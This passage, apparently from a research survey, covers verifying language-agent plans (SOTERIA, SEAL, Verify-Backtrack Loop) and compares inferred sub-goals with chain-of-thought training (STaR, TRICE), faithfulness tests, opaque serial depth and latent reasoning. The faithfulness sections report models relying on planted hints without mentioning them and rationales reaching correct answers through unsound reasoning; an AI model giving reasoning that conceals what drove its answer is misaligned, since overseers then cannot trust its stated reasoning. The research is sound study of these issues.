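The heated-apple plan is a fixed list, but many useful plans have branches, such as "if the apple is still cold, heat it again". *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans of this kind for language models that use software tools to handle airline bookings, shop orders and files. These agents are not robots, but their plans can have a similar flaw. If an airline allows a cancellation only when the passenger has not flown yet, a plan that cancels without checking this is missing a step, like the apple plan.

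The language model writes its plan as a small program. A theorem prover called Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call satisfies its preconditions, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policies. For a call to tool $a$ with inputs $\vec v$, it has to prove

$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\;\Rightarrow\;P_a(\vec v)$$

Here $\Sigma(s)$ is the set of facts available to the prover at that point in the plan, $g$ is the condition for taking this branch, and $P_a$ is the tool's precondition. For step 8 of the apple plan, $\Sigma(s)$ would include "the door is closed" and $P_a$ would include "the door is open", so the proof would fail. Soteria reports such a failure to the language model, which has eight attempts to fix the plan.

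On 207 tasks, Soteria had no policy violations with any of four language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. But Soteria also includes a monitor that checks each tool call just before it runs and blocks any call that would break a rule. He and colleagues added the parts one at a time and counted the violations in 50 airline tasks.

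| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Plan sent to the prover | 10 | 24 |
| Prover, with plans built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plans removed only a few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. Some plans ran without passing the prover, but in the full system with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 passed. If the share was similar without the monitor, most of the 12 violations in the third row came from an executor that departed from a verified plan. This is a grounding failure, even though the agent has no camera or gripper and its executor is a language model that can read the plan.

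The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the monitor enforces the same formal rules used to count violations. A language model drafted those rules from the written policies and people corrected them, but He and colleagues still found wrongly encoded and missing rules when they audited their results.

Soteria's proofs also hold only if each tool behaves as specified. The system checks this as it runs and stops if a result contradicts the specification. A cancellation tool usually does cancel the booking, but an instruction like "slice the apple" has no specification that guarantees its result.

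### Can a neural network check plans instead?

Nobody has written formal rules for most kitchens, so a neural network that could learn to check plans from examples would help. To be useful, it would have to work on plans longer than those it trained on. Sarrof, Du and colleagues proved in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) when transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can be expected to do this.

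The answer depends on how the actions work. Transformers can learn to check longer plans if actions only ever make facts true, or if every effect of an action always changes something. The microwave door is an example of the latter if the agent can open it only when it is closed and close it only when it is open. Writing 1 for open and 0 for closed, the door's state after $n$ steps is

$$\text{door}_n=\text{door}_0+\#\text{openings}-\#\text{closings}$$

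In the apple plan this gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 at step 8, so the door is closed. Transformers count well on long inputs.

The agent might also "close" a door that is already closed, which has no effect. After "open, close, close, open", the formula still gives 0, but the door is open. The network has to find the last action that mattered, however long ago it happened. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some sets of such actions are outside the class that transformers are expected to learn to check at greater lengths. The same is true of some actions whose effect depends on the current state, such as a button that toggles a light.

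Their experiments fit the theory. They trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every effect changed something, but fell as plans got longer in a task where some actions could have no effect. In a puzzle about switching lights, the network did no better than guessing when each button toggled its neighbours. It generalised perfectly when the puzzle had a separate action for every combination of lights, even though this meant eight actions for a single corner light.

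This matters for plans in ordinary language because people use both kinds of description. "Close the microwave" normally implies that it is open, whereas "make sure the microwave is closed" does not. An agent that uses phrases like the second may produce plans that a neural checker cannot learn to verify when they are long.

The theorem applies to a network that outputs a verdict immediately, but a language model that writes out the state of the kitchen after each step might avoid the problem. The networks also learned from formal plans that a program had generated as correct or incorrect. Generating such examples for kitchen descriptions would require the same rules that the neural checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

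### Comparing simulated outcomes with the words

A checker can also test the robot's movements rather than the plan, by predicting whether they would achieve the current sub-goal. Wu and colleagues built SEAL, which does this while the robot acts. After a robot model writes its next sub-goal, SEAL samples ten candidate action sequences from the same model and simulates each one to its end. GPT-4o then judges from the first image of the episode and the predicted final image whether the sequence would achieve the sub-goal. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

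In one test, the written plans were already right on familiar tasks and most failures came from the movements, so the test is a good setting for a grounding check. SEAL raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%, and it beat earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar skills. When the camera angle and background changed, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points ahead of the next best method.

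SEAL could make the heated-apple plan succeed without detecting its flaw. If the executor opened the microwave unasked and then sliced the apple in 20% of its samples, at least one of ten samples would contain that sequence with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. SEAL would probably choose that sequence if GPT-4o judged the images correctly. If no sequence passed, the result would not show whether the step was impossible or the executor was just bad at it.

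SEAL does not check the plan, so it helps the robot carry out a sensible-looking but wrong step just as it would a right one. Its judge is given only two images, so it cannot tell whether the robot salted the eggs once or twice. Wu and colleagues report that the judge can also be wrong about fine contact between the gripper and an object, or when something blocks the view. The results also depend on unusually good predictions, because SEAL simulated the actions in copies of the test environment. A real robot would need a learned world model, whose errors could make a bad sequence of actions look successful.

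### Adding missing steps during execution

Some preconditions become apparent only when the agent encounters them. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a language model keep a stack of goals, with the overall task at the bottom and the current sub-goal on top. When a sub-goal becomes active or fails, or the surroundings change significantly, the model checks whether the sub-goal contributes to the task and whether it is possible now. If it is useful but blocked, the model adds the missing prerequisite to the top of the stack and pursues that first.

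For the apple plan, the model should notice at step 8 that the microwave is closed. It would add "open the microwave", remove it once the door was open, and return to slicing. If it missed the problem and failed twice in a row, a separate prompt would be used to find the cause. Based on the answer, it could add a prerequisite, try again or give up on the sub-goal.

Their tests include ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED-style household tasks in which the agent reads room descriptions and types commands. They compared the method with ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and ReflAct, which has the model reflect on its state and goal before each action.

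| Model | ReAct | ReflAct | Verify-Backtrack Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

With 134 tasks, the lead over ReflAct amounts to one task for Qwen3.5-9B, two for GPT-4o and eleven for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains over ReAct are clearer, and the largest came from a test in which agents use apps for tasks such as settling a shared bill. Qwen3.5-9B went from 8.6% to 30.7% on the harder tasks in that test. Many of the apps refuse a request until the agent has logged in, and the error message makes the missing step fairly obvious.

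An agent can do worse with part of the method than with none of it. When Liu and colleagues removed the readiness questions, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in ALFWorld fell to 76.1%, below ReAct's 81.3%. Removing the diagnosis of failures lowered it to 79.9%. A mistaken goal can mislead the agent if it stays on top of the stack, and the model that wrote the goals also judges them.

The method cannot undo actions either. If the agent slices the apple before heating it, returning to an earlier goal does not restore the apple. An offline validity check could have caught that mistake before the agent acted. ALFWorld also does not test grounding the way a robot would, because the agent's typed commands succeed whenever the rules allow them.

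### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof shows that the plan would reach its goal if every step did what its formal version specifies. The proof applies to the agent's own plan only if the formal version means the same as the agent's words and the executor does what the formal version specifies. The proof doesn't check either condition, and neither do neural checkers that read formal plans.

Whether the apple plan is valid depends on how it is translated. If "slice the apple that is in the microwave" becomes a single action that needs an open door, the plan is invalid. If it becomes a state for a symbolic planner to reach, the planner adds a step to open the door and the plan is valid. Both translations are reasonable. A person would probably read "that is in the microwave" as identifying which apple to slice, and would open the door without thinking about it.

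Translation can also hide a doubtful assumption. In the table, five seconds in the microwave becomes "the apple is hot". That may well be true in a simulator, but a real apple would barely warm up.

SEAL and the Verify-Backtrack Loop need no formal translation, but they depend on a language model to interpret the words correctly. SEAL's separate judge, GPT-4o, provides some protection against semantic drift. It has not learned the robot's private meanings, so it should reject movements that do not fit the ordinary meaning of the words.

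The gap between proof and executor is easier to deal with, because experiments can measure it. Suppose that whenever a description's preconditions hold, the executor produces the stated effects with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever happened before. A valid plan of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The repaired apple plan has nine steps, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is 63%. The figure would be far lower for the agent that Sharma and colleagues built, because it failed at most of its walks and the plan contains four. Repairing the plan would make almost no difference until the agent could reliably walk to objects such as the microwave.

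### Tests that need no reference labels

The tests below would not need human-written descriptions to compare with the agent's own. They are proposals based on the work above, not published experiments, although the first builds on the controller swap that Jacob and colleagues used in MiniRTS.

On kitchen tasks, the experimenter would pair the executor with a controller from a different training run and compare the new pair's success rate with the original pair's on the same tasks. A validity check should first remove bad plans, so that failures they cause are not attributed to the executor. A large drop in success could mean that the original pair had developed private meanings for words. It could also mean that the executor had never seen the new controller's wording, such as "grab" instead of "pick up", so the test should include paraphrases of the original controller's descriptions as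 a control.

Another test would use a model that had never trained with the agent to predict the result of each step. It would receive the starting image and the description, but not the overall goal, and would predict a few facts, such as where the apple is and whether the door is open. The executor would then carry out the step. Some predictions would be right simply because the scene makes the next event obvious. To allow for this, the model would also make a prediction from a different description that was possible in the same scene. If $M(\tau)$ is the share of predicted facts that match what happened, the score is

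$$M(\text{actual description})-M(\text{swapped description})$$

If 80% of the facts matched with the actual description and 70% with the swapped one, the words would account for only 10 percentage points of the agreement. For an executor that mostly ignored its descriptions, this difference would be near zero, even if its behaviour looked sensible.

The translation also needs to be tested. Several language models could independently translate the same plan into formal rules, and a program could check each version. If the results differed, as they probably would for the apple plan, someone would need to examine the step that caused the difference. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same translation error.

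The most useful test may be to measure what each description requires and changes when the executor runs it. In a simulator, the experimenter could run each description many times from states that differ in one fact, such as whether the microwave is open, and record the results. These measured rules would replace the assumed ones in the validity check. If the executor reliably opened the door before slicing, the checker would drop "door is open" from the preconditions of step 8, and the original plan would pass. If step 4 left the apple in the agent's hand, the checker would report a fault at step 6 instead.

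A simulator already has the position of every apple and door that these tests need. On a real robot, a vision model would have to estimate those positions, and it could make the same mistakes about contact and hidden objects that limit SEAL's judge.

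## How does this compare with chain-of-thought reasoning in language models?

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is much like a controller that writes sub-goals for an executor. In both cases, the training data usually contains the input and the output but no text in between. Researchers have used similar methods to infer the missing text, and the results on language models show some ways inferred text can mislead.

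### One formula for both

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $z$ for the text in between. The probability of the output is a sum over every text the model could have written:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$$

For a language model, $x$ is a question, $z$ is a chain of thought (papers on this kind of training call it a rationale) and $y$ is the answer. For a latent language policy, $x$ is the goal and the camera images, $z$ is the list of sub-goal descriptions with their boundaries, and $y$ is the sequence of actions. The controller supplies $p(z\mid x)$ and the executor supplies $p(y\mid z,x)$.

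(SL)³, the method of Sharma and colleagues, looks for the single best $z$ for each demonstration. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried to raise the whole sum for questions with known answers. It has far too many terms to compute, but its gradient has a convenient form:

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} w_z\,\nabla \log p(z\mid x),\qquad w_z=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

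The share $w_z$ is the probability of rationale $z$ given that the answer is correct, so training should raise the probability of each rationale in proportion to $w_z$. We can approximate this by sampling rationales and training on those that lead to the correct answer.

The gradient is this simple because Phan and colleagues treat the answer as part of the rationale. If the last line is "the answer is (a)", then $p(y\mid z,x)$ is 1 for answer (a) and 0 for any other. The text therefore determines the answer by definition, but the formula doesn't require the earlier lines to support the last one.

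### Inferring rationales that nobody wrote

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published a year earlier, is the best-known method of this kind. It starts with a few example rationales (ten for a test of commonsense questions) and a large set of questions with answers only. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question, and the program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the right answer as a hint. The program adds successful second attempts to the training data with the hint removed, retrains the original model on all the rationales it kept, and repeats the process.

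STaR reached 72.5% on the commonsense questions with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The same model scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly and 36.6% when it was only given example rationales in its prompt. Without the hints, STaR reached 68.8%.

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps one rationale in memory for each question. At each step the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Otherwise the model trains on the stored one, so a hard question stays in the training data once the model has solved it. Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M on school mathematics and on 27 mixed reasoning tasks.

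| Training method | School mathematics | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationale | 19.4% | 70.4% |
| Rationales written by people | 58.6% | – |
| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Four new attempts per question, keeping the right ones | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 72.8% |

TRICE learned faster than the simpler method of making four new attempts, but did not beat it on school mathematics. STaR ended up with no valid rationale for about a fifth of the mathematics questions. Phan and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which approximates the expected number of right answers rather than the sum of their log-probabilities. Each question then influences training in proportion to how often the model already solves it, so a question it solves 90% of the time counts 18 times as much as one it solves 5% of the time, other things being equal.

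The steps line up with those of (SL)³ fairly well.

| | (SL)³ | STaR | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to start from | 2,000 demonstrations with written steps | About ten rationales | Three to five rationales, which the model can write itself |
| Source of missing text | A network that sees the actions | The model, with the answer as a hint if it fails | The model, or its last success |
| Test for the text | None at the labelling step | Right final answer | Right final answer |
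| What training changes | Controller, executor and labelling network | The whole model | A learned prompt |

(SL)³ also has to find where each step begins and ends, whereas a program can find a rationale's final answer by its fixed format. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) offers a closer match for the labelling network. It trains a sampler to produce rationales that fit both the question and the answer, then fine-tunes the language model on them.

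Inferring the text from the outcome is safer for sub-goals than for rationales. A label such as "pick up the knife" only has to name what the agent did, so having the action as input helps. A rationale has to justify its answer, and a model given the answer can repeat it without justifying it. In one of STaR's failures, the model was given "train station" as a hint and gave that as its answer, even though its reasoning pointed to Billy waiting for his wife at the airport. Phan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a method they abandoned, where the rationale for a problem about renovating a house calculated a loss of \$10,000 but gave the correct profit of \$70,000 as its answer.

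### When a wrong rationale earns the reward

Even without hints, keeping the rationales that reach the right answer can reward wrong reasoning. Suppose a training question asks how many eggs are on a tray with 2 rows of 2 eggs. The model either adds the two numbers, which is the wrong method but still gives 4, or multiplies them. The figures are invented, and they assume that the model sometimes makes mistakes when it multiplies.

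| Rationale | How often the model writes it | How often it reaches 4 | Share of the kept rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two numbers | 60% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Multiply the two numbers | 40% | 90% | 37.5% |

The program keeps 0.60 + 0.36 = 96% of the attempts, and the wrong rationale makes up 0.60/0.96 of them. If training reproduces these shares exactly, the model will add 62.5% of the time in the next round and about 72% of the time after five rounds. In general, with $z$ standing for the working without its last line,

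$$\frac{p(z_1\mid x,y)}{p(z_2\mid x,y)}=\frac{p(z_1\mid x)}{p(z_2\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid z_1,x)}{p(y\mid z_2,x)}$$

Each round favours whichever rationale reaches the answer more often, whether or not it is sound.

If half the questions instead ask about 3 rows of 4 eggs, where adding gives the wrong answer, 7, the wrong rationale succeeds only half the time on average, while the right one still succeeds 90% of the time. The wrong rationale's share then falls to 45% after one round and 32% after two. Varied tasks help here for much the same reason that they helped Jacob and colleagues' executors keep the meanings of words, which is that a mistake that succeeds on one task fails on another.

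Real models also make mistakes that cancel out. In one of Phan and colleagues' problems, Jamie's surname is Grey, and Bobbie's surname would be twice as long as Jamie's if two letters were removed. Samantha's surname is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. The model counted five letters in Grey instead of four and did not add back the two removed letters, but the errors cancelled, so it still gave the correct length of Samantha's surname, 7.

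Such luck is more common when there are few possible answers. Suppose 30% of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the rest end in a random guess. With five options, 68% of the rationales that reach the right answer will be sound, but with two options only 46% will be. Zelikman and colleagues identify yes-or-no questions as a problem for STaR and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning. They also found that sampling more randomly produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

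Reinforcement learning on answers alone has the same weakness, but it may still improve reasoning on balance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, training helped for any number of attempts up to 1,024, and the improvement began early. We would expect this from the egg example when questions are varied, since sound reasoning then succeeds more often.

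*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that when training data was scarce or rewards were unreliable, models that quickly reached their maximum training reward were memorising answers, and their reasoning did not support those answers. These models generalised only if they were first trained on written reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) tries to catch unsupported answers by having a reviewer score the reasoning itself. In one case, a model chose the right option in a physics question about magnets after misreading the picture. It mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole, which would attract, and the reviewer gave the reasoning a negative score.

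### What a sub-goal has that a reasoning step lacks

A language model can use everything in its context when it answers, including the original question. Sharma and colleagues' executor does not receive the goal. If the goal was to slice a tomato but the controller wrote about eggs, the executor would look for eggs. A language model could write the same irrelevant text and still answer correctly, because it still has the question. Newer robot executors that also receive the instruction are closer to the language model in this respect.

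Sub-goals also change the environment before the agent chooses the next one. After "slice the tomato", the tomato is in pieces even if slicing it was a mistake, and the next image shows this. A language model that writes a wrong line of algebra can correct it by writing more text. A sub-goal sent to an executor is more like a call to an external tool than like a model's internal text. Kambhampati and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a later position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that internal text need not mean anything to anyone else, but that the tool must be able to interpret a tool call, which may be impossible to undo.

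A physical outcome can test each sub-goal separately. If the agent attempts "pick up the knife" and its gripper is empty afterwards, the attempt failed, even if the task later succeeds. STaR and TRICE test a ten-step rationale only once, at the end. Some reasoning steps, such as a line of arithmetic, can be checked on their own, but an ordinary sentence often can't. The physical test is limited too, since holding a knife shows that the agent completed the sub-goal, not that it needed a knife.

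Demonstrations provide more evidence about the missing text than answers do. A useless rationale has a one-in-five chance of reaching the right answer to a five-option question. An ALFRED demonstration has about 50 actions, and a wrong description would have to make a whole segment of them probable to be chosen. This helps (SL)³ find descriptions that fit what the agent did.

### Do language models' answers depend on their reasoning?

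To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, experimenters often plant a hint in the question, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which such reasoning models were still substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

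Hint tests detect omissions, so a low score doesn't show that the text had no effect. A model can leave out the hint and still depend on the rest of what it wrote. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that these tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning without planted hints by looking for contradictions, such as a model that answers "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did better on this test but were not entirely faithful.

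To test dependence more directly, Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at many points and forced the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, their measure of causal importance is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model was already going to give that answer at almost every point in its reasoning.

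During reinforcement learning on answers, the score fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and ended below 0.1 on 18. Training with reasoning beat training without it by 18 percentage points on puzzles where the reasoning ended up important or sufficient, but gave no advantage where it was neither.

The measure can understate how useful the text is. Suppose a model works out its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it. The last four-fifths then contribute almost nothing to the average, although the model could not have answered without the first fifth. But this can't easily explain scores close to zero, which occur only if the answer is settled almost from the start.

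Good examples made the reasoning of Yu and colleagues' model both more sufficient and more important. With 64 rationales written by OpenAI's o3-mini, the score on eight kinds of puzzle ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity while it was still reasoning. On MMLU, which relies heavily on recalled facts, the probes could identify the answer long before another model reading the text could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond,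 with similar accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or appeared to have sudden insights almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected a large change in the answer the model was heading towards. This is evidence that phrases like "wait" are more than imitation, but the link is only between whole responses and changes, and it doesn't show that the words caused the changes.

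Tests that alter the reasoning need the same kind of control as the robot tests described earlier. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to step into a conversation or stay silent. Disrupting the reasoning often reversed the decision, but much of this effect came from breaking the expected format. When part of the reasoning was compared with neutral filler text, its content had a modest but statistically reliable effect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) proposes the stricter criterion that each alteration should lead to one particular new answer. A model that gives this answer has followed the altered step, but a drop in accuracy alone may mean only that the alteration confused the model.

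### Are intermediate tokens reasoning at all?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating chain-of-thought text as a record of thinking. They accept that it improves answers and that some passages may be interpretable, but they think any match between the passages and the model's computation may be accidental. Their main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid.

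The intermediate text in this experiment was a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The record has an entry for each time A\* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. A program can replay the entries to check that each is legal and that together they lead to the stated path, which is impossible for ordinary English reasoning.

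Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on mazes with matching search records, and others on mazes whose records had been swapped. In the swapped data, the final path was correct, but the record before it described a search through a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a legal path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Matching records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
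| Corridors | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors | Longer corridors, fewer branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Corridors | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never produced a valid record, yet they usually did as well as the others or better. Models trained on a mix of matching and swapped records were less accurate than those trained mostly on one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the text matters more than its meaning. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on random-wall mazes with matching records from 56.2% to 89.1% on that type of maze, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

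This is strong evidence that intermediate text can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The models trained on matching records are less persuasive evidence that meaningful text goes unused. On corridor mazes, 97.7% of their correct paths came with a completely valid record. In a separate test of longer searches, this figure was 61.7% for records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, but a single illegal entry makes a record invalid. If each entry takes five tokens, such a record has about 750 entries, and independent errors in fewer than one in a thousand entries would account for the result. The models could make errors this rarely and still be using their records.

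The main reply to the critique is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before until it produces a token. To go further, it has to write something and read it back. If a network can do at most 100 such steps between tokens, it can't solve a problem that needs 1,000 without passing intermediate results through at least nine tokens.

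Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as chain of thought. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more specific version of the measure. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have depths within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, deeper hidden computation is not the main reason these models are much better at long problems.

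The reply and the maze results can both be right. A swapped record contains nothing about the current maze, so a model that reproduces such text gains little serial computation from it. The maze models must have found their paths within the network's own depth, while writing out the path, or by encoding useful information in their choice of irrelevant entries. In the first two cases, the mazes would not have needed the record, much as the recall questions in Boppana and colleagues' tests did not need long reasoning. The serial argument applies to problems that need long reasoning.

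But the argument shows only that information must pass through the text, not that a reader will understand it. A model could express its intermediate results in ordinary words with private meanings. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the answer. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its answers, including the wrong ones. Their advice is good when someone can check the answer. But a robot's answer may be an action that can't be undone, such as slicing a tomato, so checking the text beforehand is useful in a way that it isn't for a maze.

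### What carries over to controllers and executors

The egg example applies to any agent trained only on successful attempts. Such an agent's executor might fetch the knife when the controller asks for the spoon. Testing each sub-goal separately would catch this mistake, and varied tasks would also help if some of them required a spoon.

Difficulty probably matters for robots too, but for a different reason. A list of four sub-goals has perhaps fifteen words, so it adds little serial computation, and the agent gets a new image after every step anyway. The earlier robot tests suggest that the executor is more likely to need text when the image is missing information.

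The maze result should not carry over to an executor like the one in (SL)³, which does not receive the goal and so cannot make up for a description that belongs to another task. It could carry over to robot models whose executors also receive the instruction, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with them. Researchers would train one model on sub-goal descriptions that match its demonstrations and another on descriptions swapped between tasks, then compare their success when both generate text before acting. If the second model did as well as the first, the improvement from writing sub-goals would not depend on their content.

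## Does a sub-goal have to be in words for an agent to plan over it?

To search over sub-goals, an agent has to generate them, predict their results and score those results, none of which requires words. The agent could represent "pick up the knife" as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and pass that to the executor. A vector is quicker to generate than a sentence and can hold details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of the gripper, but people can't read it.

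### Reasoning in hidden states

At each position in a text, a language model calculates a vector called the hidden state and uses it to choose the next token. In ordinary chain of thought, the chosen token then becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried leaving out the token in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their method, Coconut, feeds the hidden state straight back into the model. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $e(x)$ is the input vector for token $x$, the next input is

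$$e(x_{t+1})\ \text{ in ordinary reasoning},\qquad h_t\ \text{ in Coconut}$$

The model first learns from written reasoning. Training then replaces the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on, while the model learns to predict the remaining text. A model trained on vectors from the start, without this gradual schedule, did no better than one with no reasoning at all.

Hao and colleagues tested small GPT-2 models on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented concepts. For example, given that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, the model must decide whether Rex the dax is a blicket or a gorple. The puzzles are difficult because many chains of statements don't lead to the answer.

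| Reasoning | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Meaningless pause tokens, same schedule | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| None | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Coconut was worse than written steps at mathematics but much better at ProsQA, where it also needed 14 tokens instead of 49. Hao and colleagues thought that the model was searching through possible paths. In one puzzle, they made it switch to text after a single vector, and the most probable next concept was "lempus", at 0.33. When it switched after two vectors, the most probable was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch. They concluded that one vector could keep several paths open, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

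The pause tokens are a reason to doubt this, because they did almost as well on ProsQA while carrying no information from one step to the next. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the vectors from fine-tuned Coconut models, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first vector, so the models had apparently found it in a single pass. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a pause-token model that had no feedback loop. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that disturbing Coconut's vectors had much less effect than disturbing written reasoning.

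The vectors matter in some settings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simpler version of ProsQA, and a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them. These models also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once. On arithmetic, removing the vectors cut the accuracy of Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model from 35.7% to 7.7%. Some of that drop may have come from a lack of practice at working without them. A version that had kept revisiting other training stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% when its vectors were removed, presumably because it went back to writing out its steps.

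The training schedule seems to be part of the problem. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked how responsive models were to their reasoning during training. Coconut lost this responsiveness at the stage that removed its last written step, or one stage earlier, while models that reasoned in writing kept it throughout. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reduced the shortcut on ProsQA by reusing examples from earlier stages and by training the early vectors to predict only the next step, so that the model did not keep seeing the final answer.

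### LAGO: sub-goals as predicted states

A robot's sub-goal can have a clearer meaning than one of Coconut's vectors, because it can stand for a state of the world. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* uses such sub-goals in a system called LAGO. The user gives an instruction in words, such as "reach the left of the dragon", but LAGO represents everything between the instruction and the movements as vectors.

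An image encoder turns each camera image into a set of vectors $z$. One network then predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The same network also takes the current state, the instruction and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the state the agent should reach after completing that fraction of the remaining task.

LAGO learned its sub-goals from 10,000 demonstrations, each with a single instruction and no list of steps. Training picks an earlier image $j$ and a later image $k$ from a recording of $G$ images, sets

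$$\rho=\frac{k-j}{G-1-j}$$

and has the network predict the later state from the earlier one. In a recording of 41 images numbered from 0, image 20 is halfway from the start, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Because any moment can serve as a sub-goal, nobody has to decide where one step ends or what to call it. This avoids both of the problems that (SL)³ was built to solve.

To act, LAGO predicts five sub-goals, at $\rho$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It generates 300 sequences of ten actions, predicts the states that each would produce, and keeps the 30 best. It then generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The cost of a sequence with predicted states $\tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_H$ is

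$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda^k\left(-\tau\log\sum_{h=1}^{H}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,d(\tilde z_h,z_k)\Big)\right)$$

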